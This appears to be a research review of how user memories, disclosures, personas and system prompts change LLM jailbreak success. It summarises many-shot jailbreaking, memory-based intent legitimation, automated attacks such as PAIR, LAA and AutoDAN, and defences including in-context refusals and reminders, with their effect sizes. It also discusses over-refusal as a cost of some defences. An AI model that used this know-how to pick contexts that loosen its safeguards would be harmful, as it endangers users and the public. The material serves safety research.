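Guo and colleagues kept every request free of elaborate jailbreak techniques, so their results can't show whether harmless memories make a jailbreak more effective. They compare intent legitimation with role-playing jailbreaks only in their discussion.

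The closest they come is a set of 1,986 single-sentence requests that a language model wrote from the users' histories. The model was instructed to hide an unsafe aim inside a request that looked legitimate, which is a much simpler disguise than most jailbreaks use.

In Qwen3-235B, tailoring and memories reinforced each other. Without memories, the attack success rate was 11.4% on tailored requests and 11.8% on ordinary ones, so tailoring alone made almost no difference. MemOS memories raised the rate by 17.9 points on tailored requests and 11.4 points on ordinary ones, an interaction contrast of about 6.5 points. GPT-4o-mini did not show this effect. The same memory system raised its rate by 3.4 points on tailored requests and 5.6 points on ordinary ones. The two sets contain different requests, so neither model's contrast isolates the effect of tailoring.

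The rates also varied widely between users. With MemOS, Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers to 40.8% of the tailored requests from Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally. For Evan, whose history was mostly routine, the figure was 15.9%. Guo and colleagues conclude that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk. But the model also gave more harmful answers to Deborah's requests than to Evan's when it had no memories, so the requests explain part of the gap.

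### The same model, moved both ways

User context had opposite effects on DeepSeek 3.2 in two studies. In Yildirim's experiment, a biography and a mental health disclosure made the model refuse harmful tasks more often and complete less of them. In PS-Bench, by Guo and colleagues, every memory system more than doubled the model's rate of harmful answers.

The tasks may account for this. Yildirim asked an agent to carry out malicious jobs with tools, whereas PS-Bench mostly asks for information or opinions. Yildirim also attached the same biography to every task, while a memory system looks for memories related to the request, so it is more likely to find one that seems to explain the request. Guo and colleagues also instructed the model to reply in a natural, spoken tone and to use memories where appropriate, which may have encouraged it to be accommodating. Neither study varied these features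 one at a time, so we don't know which of them reversed the effect. User context does not make DeepSeek 3.2 consistently safer or less safe.

### Do the memories supply an excuse?

Memories could make a model produce more harmful answers without giving it any reason to think a request is legitimate. A more personal conversation might simply make the model more compliant. Guo and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for their explanation.

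The researchers first added 50 synthetic conversations to the histories, each about irritability, depression, disease, financial difficulty or loneliness. Harmful answers rose mainly in the categories that matched the added theme. They conclude that the effect depends on how closely the memories match the request rather than on how many there are.

The match probably matters, but this test can't establish how much. The researchers measured the changes against a model with no memories, so the changes include the effect of the original histories, and each theme had only two users. Their appendix shows that the amount of context matters too. When they raised the number of retrieved memories from one to ten, GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate rose from 25.1% to 31.2% with LDAgent and from 26.4% to 31.9% with MemOS. Adding a written profile of the user to three memories raised the rate by 5.6 points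 with LDAgent and 6.7 points with MemOS.

They also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-8B as it processed a set of clearly malicious requests and a set of ordinary instructions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The main direction separated the two sets, so they treated it as a measure of harmful intent. PS-Bench's requests lay near the malicious end without memories, but moved towards the harmless end when memories from A-Mem were added.

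Intent legitimation predicts this, but the added text alone could also explain it. A prompt about hiking that ends in a harmful request contains more ordinary text than the request alone, which could shift the model's activity along the same direction whether or not the model infers a legitimate intent. Adding an equally long but irrelevant passage would test this. A stronger test would push the model's activity back towards the malicious end and check whether refusals return.

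The memories retrieved by Mem0 give another reason for doubt. In an example involving a suicidal user, they included fragments such as "Learned lots of techniques", which justify little, if anything. Mem0 usually increased harmful answers less than the other systems did, but it still increased them in every model. Intent legitimation may well explain the kiln example and much of the rest, while some of the increase may come simply from the presence of personal text.

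### Detection and reflection

Guo and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem without deleting any memories. Before answering, a model checks the retrieved memories for anything that could make the request seem acceptable. It then writes a two-to-four-sentence reminder that the assistant should not use personal information to justify or soften its response to a dangerous request.

On GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the attack success rate from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU, and from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-Mem, an average relative reduction of about 27%. The researchers take this as evidence that intent legitimation is the main reason memories make the model less safe.

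The size of the reduction suggests that the reminder did more than cancel the effect of the memories. Cancelling that effect alone should have returned GPT-4o-mini's rate to about 23.1%, its level without memories, but with MemOS and MemU the rate fell well below that. The instructions for writing the reminder also list several kinds of request the assistant should refuse, so the reminder works partly as an ordinary safety prompt. Testing the same reminder without any memories would show how much of the benefit is unrelated to the memories.

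Accuracy on questions about the users' past conversations barely changed with the memory systems MemOS and MemU. With A-Mem, it fell by 19% or 29%, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting tables is correct.

These questions don't measure over-refusal, which could be the more serious problem. The instructions list expressions of distress and hopelessness as grounds for refusal, with gentle redirection only afterwards. The intervention could therefore replace one wrong guess about the user with another if the model turns away someone who mentions feeling hopeless while asking for ordinary help.

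### When context makes answers safer

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that context helps. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, contains 14,000 scenarios on sensitive subjects such as health, money and relationships. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered each question with and without a structured profile covering attributes such as the user's age, job, health and emotional state. The profile raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, and every model improved. Of the attributes tested one at a time, mental health and emotional state helped most.

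These results conflict with PS-Bench less than they seem to. In a typical PENGUIN question, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years, which no model should refuse to discuss. The score averages the answer's sensitivity to risk, its empathy and how well it fits the user's circumstances, and a model can hardly fit its answer to circumstances it hasn't been given. PENGUIN therefore shows that context helps a model advise someone who asks in good faith, while PS-Bench tests whether context makes it answer requests it should refuse. The same memory could improve a model's advice and also make it more likely to answer those requests.

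In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit. They collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had o3 judge the same answers with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the average score fell from about 5 out of 7 to about 3 when o3 saw the profile. For example, advice on getting in shape for a big event may suit a healthy runner but endanger a teenager who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

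The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the user to the question itself. For highly vulnerable users, this raised the score from about 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score from a judge without the user's profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to share. The two lists largely overlapped, so users may be willing to disclose many of the relevant facts. But the researchers did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, and people may share less in practice than they say they would.

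A model can also ask the user for missing context. Wu and colleagues built RAISE, a system that decides what to ask and when it has enough information to answer. On the project page for *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, the average score rises from 2.86 to 3.56 when the model can hold off answering until it has enough information, and to 3.77 when a planner also chooses the questions. The full system asked 2.7 questions on average. This approach should work well for people who want good advice, though users can lie in their replies to get a harmful answer.

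### What an attacker can leave out

An honest user mentions whatever seems relevant, but an attacker can choose the context that works best. A simple inequality makes the consequence clear. Let ASR(m, a, c) be the success rate of attack a on model m when the user supplies context c, and let C be all the contexts the attacker could supply, including none. An attacker who knows which context works best achieves

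max over c in C of ASR(m, a, c) ≥ ASR(m, a, no context)

Context can't make an attacker less successful if they fully control it and know which details work, because they can leave out a disclosure that would make the model more cautious and keep, or invent, a background that makes it more helpful. Real attackers won't always know which details work, so some will do worse. But a company shouldn't count on their ignorance, since testing a few versions takes little effort.

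A typed disclosure can therefore protect only users who leave it in their prompts, as many users in crisis do. Storing it in a profile extends the protection to later conversations, until the user deletes the disclosure or opens another account.

A system that stores memories also keeps the ones that loosen its safeguards. Guo and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which the system stores a permissive answer and later retrieves it, making the next harmful request seem more normal. They tested requests one at a time, so the loop remains a hypothesis.

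### Signals the provider infers

Age prediction gives the user less control. OpenAI's signals now include the general topics of a user's conversations. An updated prediction can move an established adult account into ChatGPT for Teens, the restricted version OpenAI announced in August 2026. A teenager could still try to avoid this by using ChatGPT as an adult would.

OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction is "not perfect". When it introduced the system in January 2026, it promised to improve the accuracy but gave no error rate. The only reported figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which found, according to The Decoder, that the system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week would not get the teen protections. The figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and the system may have improved since.

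No matching figure exists for adults classed as minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version. If ChatGPT had 900 million adult users and wrongly restricted 5% of them, that would be 45 million adults. Alongside 88 million correctly identified minors, they would make up about a third of the restricted accounts. A more cautious system would catch more minors but also restrict more adults.

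In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an outside test in October 2026, testers used accounts registered to adults over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers may have used their accounts in ways that looked adult, so the result doesn't show how often the system misses real teenagers. But it does show that a user can clearly state their age to the chatbot without changing the account's protections.

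The institute found a similar problem with alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. If the system needs that much history, users will find it harder to manipulate with one message, but it may also miss an emergency on a new account.

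A correct age prediction determines which safeguards apply but doesn't guarantee that they work. The institute found that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role play for teenagers, but missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made across the mental health conditions tested. A teenager who can't remove the age signal might still use a jailbreak to get past the restrictions it triggers. Neither OpenAI's descriptions nor the institute's summary reports how often such attempts succeed.

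### Signals the provider verifies

Companies also use information about users to relax safeguards, most visibly in cybersecurity, where the same request can come from a defender or a criminal. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* (October 2026) describes a programme for verified security professionals with three levels of access. Members get "reduced blocking classifiers", so the filters interrupt less of their work. Other users can still review code or look for vulnerabilities in their own software, but the filters may block work such as malware analysis.

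Some blocks remain even for verified users. An earlier version of Anthropic's page distinguished work with legitimate defensive uses from activities that are almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware. Users could not apply through the programme to have the block on those activities lifted. This limits the damage if Anthropic approves the wrong person.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduces classifier refusals for vetted defenders but still restricts requests that could cause real-world harm. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individual members need a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to meet the plan and security requirements. The key makes sense because anyone who took over a trusted account would also gain its privileges.

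Verification establishes who someone is and is much harder to fake than a sentence claiming to be a security researcher, but a qualified professional can still misuse the access. There seems to be no public figure for how often either programme wrongly approves or rejects applicants, so we can't compare their accuracy with that of age prediction.

Both companies require stronger evidence to relax a safeguard than OpenAI requires to tighten one. OpenAI can move an account into ChatGPT for Teens based on a pattern of use, but an adult must provide a selfie or an identity document to leave it. Stored memories can loosen safeguards without such evidence. In PS-Bench, a few unverified details about a user's hobbies could make a model more willing to answer a harmful request, even though no one had decided to trust the user more.

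## The view that cues and attacks add up on a hidden scale

On this view, a protective cue keeps its influence during a jailbreak, but that influence often isn't visible in the refusal rate. Each piece of context adds evidence for or against compliance, and the model responds to the total, measured in log-odds. The probability of compliance is an S-shaped function of that total. It hardly changes while the total is very low, rises steeply as the total passes zero, and flattens near 100%.

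A cue that always lowered the total by the same amount would seem to do little against a weak attack, a lot against a moderate one, and little again against a strong one.

To test this, researchers need an attack whose strength they can raise in small steps. The many-shot attack is well suited because its strength depends on how many examples it contains.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave models long invented dialogues in which an assistant complied with one harmful request after another, followed by the request they wanted to test. The attack had only recently become practical, because the longest prompts models could accept grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments models read) to as many as 10 million.

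The researchers used requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the harmful behaviour. All five models date from 2023.

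Success rates reveal little while an attack almost always fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, whether or not it would have given that answer. The average negative logarithm of this probability followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches as the number of examples grows. If α were 0.5 and K were zero, an attacker would need four times as many examples to halve the value.

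Similar power laws appeared when the examples came from harmless tests of logic, trivia and common sense. This suggests that the attack relies on *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The attack may therefore be hard to block without damaging this useful ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples and so needed fewer.

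### What safety training changed

Safety training could weaken the attack by making harmful answers less likely before any examples are given, or by reducing the effect of each example. Anil and colleagues measured both effects during supervised training and during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. Harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but α did not fall, so the curve started higher and kept roughly the same slope.

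They then trained a model against the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. The slope again barely changed. They got the same result when they used reinforcement learning to train a smaller version of Claude 2.0 against the attack.

A higher starting point still forces the attacker to use more examples. If K is zero, the curve reaches a given level t at n = (C/t)^(1/α) examples. With α at 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed. That may be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts, but it can't protect a model at every prompt length. Anything that then halves C cuts the number back by the same factor of four.

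Other jailbreaks can have that effect. Anil and colleagues combined the many-shot attack with one based on competing objectives, and harmful answers became more likely at every length they tested. In a replication on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, the many-shot attack with 128 examples succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0, and adding other attacks raised this to around 40%. These results show that combining attacks can make them more effective, but not that their effects add in log-odds.

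An adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised by automated search to produce compliance, fits the additive view less well. It made harmful answers much more likely when the prompt contained no examples, but had far less effect in longer prompts. Anil and colleagues suspect that the suffix's effect depends on its position in the prompt.

Anil and colleagues also tested two defences that change only the prompt. Without a defence, an attack with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the attack lowered this to 54%, while placing a written warning before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. The refusals changed the log-odds of success by about −0.3 and the warning by about −4.3, so a short instruction can outweigh a much longer set of examples. They left open how much the warning would reduce the model's usefulness.

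### A defence that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that training could change the slope after all. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The two researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate reply. They also tested *input sanitisation*, which strips out the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, so that an attacker has to invent substitutes.

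Training weakened the effect of adding examples on all four test sets, and on three of them more examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. When 48 examples encouraged the model to insult the user, the original model replied appropriately 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge, and the trained model did so 97% or 100% of the time. Sanitisation alone stopped nearly all the attacks in the three sets of harmful requests but let many of the insults through.

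Ackerman and Panickssery credit the trained model's ability to generalise to their training data, in which half of the attacks used invented markers. They report that a model trained without invented markers did not generalise beyond its training set. The training also reduced over-refusal, but judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations.

On the remaining test set, the trained model's curve still fell slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start to work there at around 256 examples, far more than the 48 they tested. Their results come from one small model and fairly short prompts, so they don't show that the defence would hold at the prompt lengths Anil and colleagues used. But they do show that training can change more than the curve's starting point.

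The additive view is consistent with both findings because it doesn't fix how much each example counts. But it needs a rule for how the examples combine with each other and with the rest of the prompt.

### The belief model

Bayes' theorem supplies one such rule. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat a model as uncertain about which behaviour the prompt calls for. Each example multiplies the odds of a behaviour by how much better that behaviour explains the example. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With two possible behaviours, harmful and safe, their law implies:

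log-odds of harmful behaviour = log(prior odds) + k · n · log(P₁/P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that harmful and safe behaviour would produce the example, and k measures how efficiently the model learns from it.

Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior odds of harmful behaviour but did not make that behaviour harder to learn from examples, which agrees with the original many-shot study. The effect may depend on the type of training. In small models trained on artificial data, light supervised training mainly changed the priors, while a method that contrasts good and bad answers also changed what the models had learned about each behaviour.

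A good fit doesn't prove that a model works this way. Across seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, and three other curves had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues accept that their results are merely compatible with a Bayesian account.

A stronger test needs a second influence besides the examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) uses activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Its formula has three parts.

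They begin with the prior odds. Let c be a behaviour, such as answering as a psychopath would, and let c′ be its absence. After the model reads a set of examples x, Bayes' theorem gives:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The prior odds don't depend on the examples, so Bigelow and colleagues replace the logarithm of the prior odds with a constant, b. This constant is negative for a behaviour that safety training discourages.

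The examples then supply evidence. If all N examples match the behaviour and count equally, the evidence grows in proportion to N. Earlier studies had found diminishing returns from adding examples, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply N by a discount, N^(−α). The evidence becomes γN^(1−α), where the constant γ measures the strength of the evidence.

Finally, steering adds m copies of a direction d to the model's internal activity. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents the behaviour *linearly*, meaning that a weighted sum of its activity gives the log-odds of the behaviour. Adding m · d then changes that sum by a fixed amount, a · m, regardless of the prompt. The complete formula is:

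log-odds of c = b + γN^(1−α) + a · m

They also assume that the model gives the matching answer with a probability equal to its belief in c, which is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). No term in the formula multiplies N by m, so steering has the same effect in log-odds however many examples the prompt contains. The behaviour reaches 50% when the log-odds are zero, which happens at:

N* = [−(b + a · m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

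### How well the formula predicted behaviour

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one each on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Prompts contained up to 128 examples. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's average behaviour, then predicted its behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit.

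The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. The model needed fewer examples to adopt a trait when steered towards it, and more when steered away. The predicted crossover points, N*, had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Overall predictions were about as good for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which began to adopt the traits after only a few examples.

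The formula therefore predicted the joint effect of examples and steering well. But the high correlation is fairly weak evidence for the formula, because any smooth curve that rises from near 0% to near 100% in about the right place would also produce one. A harder test would be to add a term that multiplies N by m and check whether the predictions improve.

The formula also stopped working when steering was strong. Answers drifted towards 50%, even after many examples that should have settled them. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Ackerman and Panickssery had similar trouble using steering as a defence against many-shot attacks, because it was either too weak to help or strong enough to disrupt ordinary in-context learning. However, they steered the model's representation of who had written the text, not its belief in a harmful trait.

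### What an additive cue would do

None of these experiments tested refusals or information about the user, but the formula shows what to expect if a protective cue worked like steering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of compliance after N examples are −6 + √N. Compliance reaches 50% at 36 examples, where the log-odds are zero. A protective cue that lowers the log-odds by 1 moves that point to 49 examples.

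| Harmful examples | Compliance without cue | Compliance with cue | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.09% | 0.16 |
| 16 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.2 |
| 36 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 49 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 100 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |

The cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every row, but an attacker can get back to 50% by adding 13 more examples. A cue worth −4 would move the crossover to 100 examples, which is a minor obstacle unless the model accepts only short prompts. Adding a second jailbreak worth +3 would lower the crossover without the cue from 36 examples to 9.

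A cue may also delay compliance by fewer examples in models that learn faster. If each example in this calculation counted twice as much, compliance would reach 50% at 9 examples, and a cue worth −1 would raise that number only to about 12.

The table also shows which experiments could distinguish this view from the claim that jailbreaks override cues. If the attack had completely erased the cue's effect, compliance with the cue present would be 98.2% at 100 examples instead of 95.3%, a difference that would take many trials to detect. At 36 examples the figures would be 50% and 26.9%, which are easy to tell apart. Researchers can therefore learn more about a cue from an attack that succeeds about half the time than from one that always works, such as the jailbreak that cut DeepSeek 3.2's refusals to zero in Yildirim's experiment.

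### When a cue changes the meaning of an attack

A sentence about the user differs from steering, because the model has to interpret it along with the rest of the prompt. If u is the cue and x is the attack, Bayes' theorem gives:

log-odds of c = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(u|c) / p(u|c′)] + log [p(x|c, u) / p(x|c′, u)]

The last term is the evidence from the attack, which can depend on the cue. The cue and the attack have separate, fixed effects only if that evidence does not depend on the cue.

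Simple additivity seems plausible when a remark about the user's hobbies precedes a list of unrelated examples. It is less plausible for the conversations that Schoene and Canca tested, in which users disclosed an intent to harm themselves and then described their questions as academic. The disclosure should make the academic purpose harder to believe, so the claim should influence the model less than it would in another conversation. If the model reasoned well about its users, the two effects would not simply add here, and its answers would be safer.

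Many jailbreaks are also continuous text, not lists of similar examples. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) asked a language model to rate emotions such as happiness and fear after each sentence of a story. The ratings followed smooth paths through a space with only a few dimensions, and steering shifted those paths towards the chosen emotion. But the researchers found belief harder to model directly in free-form text, because the amount of evidence varies so much from one text to another. Compliance with a persona attack may likewise depend on several hidden scales, and the attack's strength can't be calculated from a number of examples.

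### Examples of refusal as a defence

If examples of compliance make a model more likely to comply, examples of refusal should make it more likely to refuse. Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that wrote *Jailbroken*, tested this in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). In their method, *in-context defence*, the company deploying the model places one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message.

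Their theoretical argument resembles the Bayesian one. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful part, with weight λ, and a safe part, with weight 1 − λ. Each example favours the part it came from by more than Δ in log-odds. To bring the model within ε of the harmful part's level of risk, it is enough to have k harmful examples, where:

k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

For safe examples, 1 − λ replaces λ. If λ is 0.01, ε is 0.05 and Δ is 1, nine harmful examples are enough to make the model behave harmfully, but four refusals are enough to make it behave safely. Safe behavior takes fewer examples because the model is already mostly safe. The argument assumes that earlier examples change only the balance between the two parts, not how either part would answer.

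The defence worked best against attacks not designed with it in mind. Two refusals cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes developed on other models from 60% to 4% on Vicuna 7B, a small open model, and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2 7B. An adaptive attacker, who optimised the suffix with the refusals in place, still succeeded against Vicuna 75% of the time, compared with 95% without the defence.

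Zeming Wei and colleagues also placed refusals before harmful examples in the same prompt, which is the most direct test of whether the two effects add up. The table gives the attack success rate on Vicuna 7B and the corresponding changes in log-odds.

| Harmful examples | No refusals | One refusal | Two refusals | Log-odds change, one refusal | Log-odds change, two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
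| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% | −1.45 | −2.15 |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% | −0.29 | −0.37 |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% | −1.54 | −1.66 |

The refusals lowered the success rate in every case, as the view predicts, and enough harmful examples could still overcome them. But the size of the effect doesn't match the simplest version of the view. A fixed shift of −1.45 would have lowered the success rate at five examples from 45% to about 16%, but it only fell to 38%.

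Perhaps each refusal is just one more example in the prompt, so it counts for less as harmful examples accumulate. This could explain why 20 refusals had so little effect against 205 harmful examples in Claude 2.0, but not why the effect in Vicuna almost disappeared at five examples and returned at ten.

Averaging over different requests might explain why the shifts differ. Suppose that half the requests have log-odds of +3 and the other half −3, so the average success rate is 50%. Lowering every request's log-odds by 1.45 reduces the average to about 42%, a shift of only −0.33 in the log-odds of the average. The shift is smaller because the requests are far from the middle of the curve, where the same change in log-odds changes the success rate less. The refusals could therefore have had a constant effect on each request's log-odds while the average moved by different amounts. Checking this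 would require measuring each request's success rate over repeated attempts.

The defence had little effect on two general benchmarks, but neither tests whether a model refuses legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. A few refusals at the start of every conversation could plausibly make a model refuse more of these requests.

### What would refute the view

The view can explain why a cue seems weaker under attack, or even seems to have no effect. It can't easily explain a cue that makes a model refuse a request more often without an attack and less often with one, because changing the scale can't reverse the direction of an effect.

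The reversal has to occur on a single request, because an average over several requests can reverse even when every effect is additive. Suppose a cue lowers the log-odds of compliance from −1 to −2 on one request and raises them from −6 to −5 on another. Average compliance falls by about 7 points, mostly because of the first request. Now suppose an attack adds 6 to the log-odds of both. The cue then lowers compliance on the first request only from 99% to 98%, but raises it on the second from 50% to 73%, so average compliance rises by about 11 points. This could happen in real data, because the memories in PS-Bench made GPT-4o-mini safer on some categories of request and less safe on others.

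The outcome also has to be compliance itself, which rules out the reversal in Gemini 3 Pro's harm scores in Yildirim's experiment.

The view is hard to disprove without a reversal. Its defenders can let the cue's effect vary by request, give later evidence less weight, or add more hidden scales, but each change makes the view fit more possible results and so weakens its predictions. To test it fairly, researchers would have to estimate the cue's effect on each request without an attack, then use that estimate to predict the compliance rate under attacks of several strengths before running them.

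## The view that the result depends on the exact combination

On this view, the effect of a piece of context depends on the model, the accompanying attack and the user's request. This means that no cue is protective or harmful in general, and a result from one combination does not reliably predict the result from another.

On this view, both the size and the direction of a cue's effect depend on the exact combination, and nobody can predict the direction without running the test. Few people would deny that the size varies, but the claim about direction is more controversial. If that claim is right, a statement such as "health disclosures make models more cautious" isn't even roughly true, and a company would have to test every combination it cares about.

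### One attack in six states

The main evidence comes from an August 2026 study by Park and colleagues, which varied the *operational state* that earlier context puts a model in. Five states came from personality prompts, one for each of the "Big Five" traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The sixth state had no personality prompt.

They tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024, against three automated attacks. PAIR has a second language model rewrite a request in response to the target's replies. LAA also uses the probabilities the target assigns to possible words. AutoDAN has full access to the target and improves its prompts through repeated selection. The researchers prepared each attack against the model with no personality prompt, then sent the same text to that model in all six states.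 They also turned off random sampling, so chance variation between replies couldn't explain the differences.

The success rate was 0% in every state without an attack, and the states differed only when an attack was present. An additive hidden scale could also produce this pattern. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats ordinary safety and robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. The table gives the attack success rate for two of the seven models, as a percentage of 50 requests.

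| Model and attack | No prompt | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |

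The conscientious prompt tells the model to be cautious and consider the consequences of its actions, yet it raised LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. It had almost no effect on the other two attacks. AutoDAN's success rate stayed the same, while PAIR's rose by 4 points (two requests) according to the paper's text or fell by 2 points (one request) according to its table.

The agreeable prompt, which describes the model as a moral compass, cut AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. On Mistral 7B, it raised the same attack's success rate from 8% to 18%.

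In 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. But if the six states differed only by chance, the state with no prompt would have the highest rate in about one pair in six, so at least one personality would still beat it in 17 or 18 pairs. Counting how often each personality raised or lowered success across the 21 pairs is more informative.

| Personality | Raised success | Lowered success | No change |
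|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Extraverted | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Neurotic | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Conscientious | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Agreeable | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Every personality raised success in some pairs and lowered it in others, as the view predicts, although many of the changes amount to one or two requests. But three personalities raised success more than twice as often as they lowered it, so there seems to be a general tendency with a lot of variation around it.

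### How far the largest jump extends

The jump on Llama-2-7B persisted when Park and colleagues repeated the 50-request test on 520 requests from the same benchmark, AdvBench. The conscientious prompt raised LAA's success rate from 1.5% to 53.8%. On two other benchmarks, however, the attack never succeeded against this model in any state. Those results were scored with a simpler judge that only detects refusal phrases, but this is unlikely to explain the zeros, because the same judge gave a 56% success rate for the conscientious prompt on the original 50 requests.

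The jump may also depend on the model's *temperature*. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, while higher temperatures add randomness. With no personality prompt, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased LAA's success on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 20%. The higher temperature made the states more alike under LAA but less alike under AutoDAN.

An attacker doesn't seem to need to know the model's state. When the researchers prepared LAA separately for each personality, about 80% of the attack texts were identical to the originals, and success rates changed by at most 12 points. They did not repeat this check with AutoDAN, so an attacker who adapted AutoDAN to the agreeable prompt might recover much of the success it lost on Llama-3.1-8B.

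### Everyday roles

Few companies give their assistant a neurotic personality, so Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as "English Tutor" and "Data Analyst". On Llama-2-13B, LAA's baseline success rate was 14%. The role prompts changed it by amounts ranging from −10 percentage points for a performance engineer to +50 for a philosophy tutor.

On the smaller Llama-2-7B, all 15 roles raised the attack's success rate, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. The most dangerous roles also differed between the two models. The philosophy tutor was the worst role for the larger model, at 64%, but one of the safer ones for the smaller model, at 24%. A front-end developer role lowered success on the larger model to 6% and raised it on the smaller one to 68%. Across all 15 roles, the rank correlation between the two models is close to zero, so the order for one would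 not have helped predict the order for the other. This is some of the best evidence for the view, since both models come from the same family and faced the same attack.

All five personalities raised LAA's success on Llama-2-7B too. Perhaps almost any system prompt makes this model more vulnerable to this attack. A neutral prompt of similar length would have tested this. The prompt's content must still matter, because success rates differ widely between roles.

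### What survives rewording

Even if a result depends on the exact combination, it may not depend much on the exact wording. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten close paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them on Llama-2-13B under LAA. The average success rates were 46.8% for openness, 36.8% for neuroticism, 34.8% for extraversion, 20.0% for conscientiousness and 18.4% for agreeableness, the same order as with the original prompts. Differences between traits accounted for about 74% of the variance among the paraphrases, so the model was responding largely to what the prompts meant.

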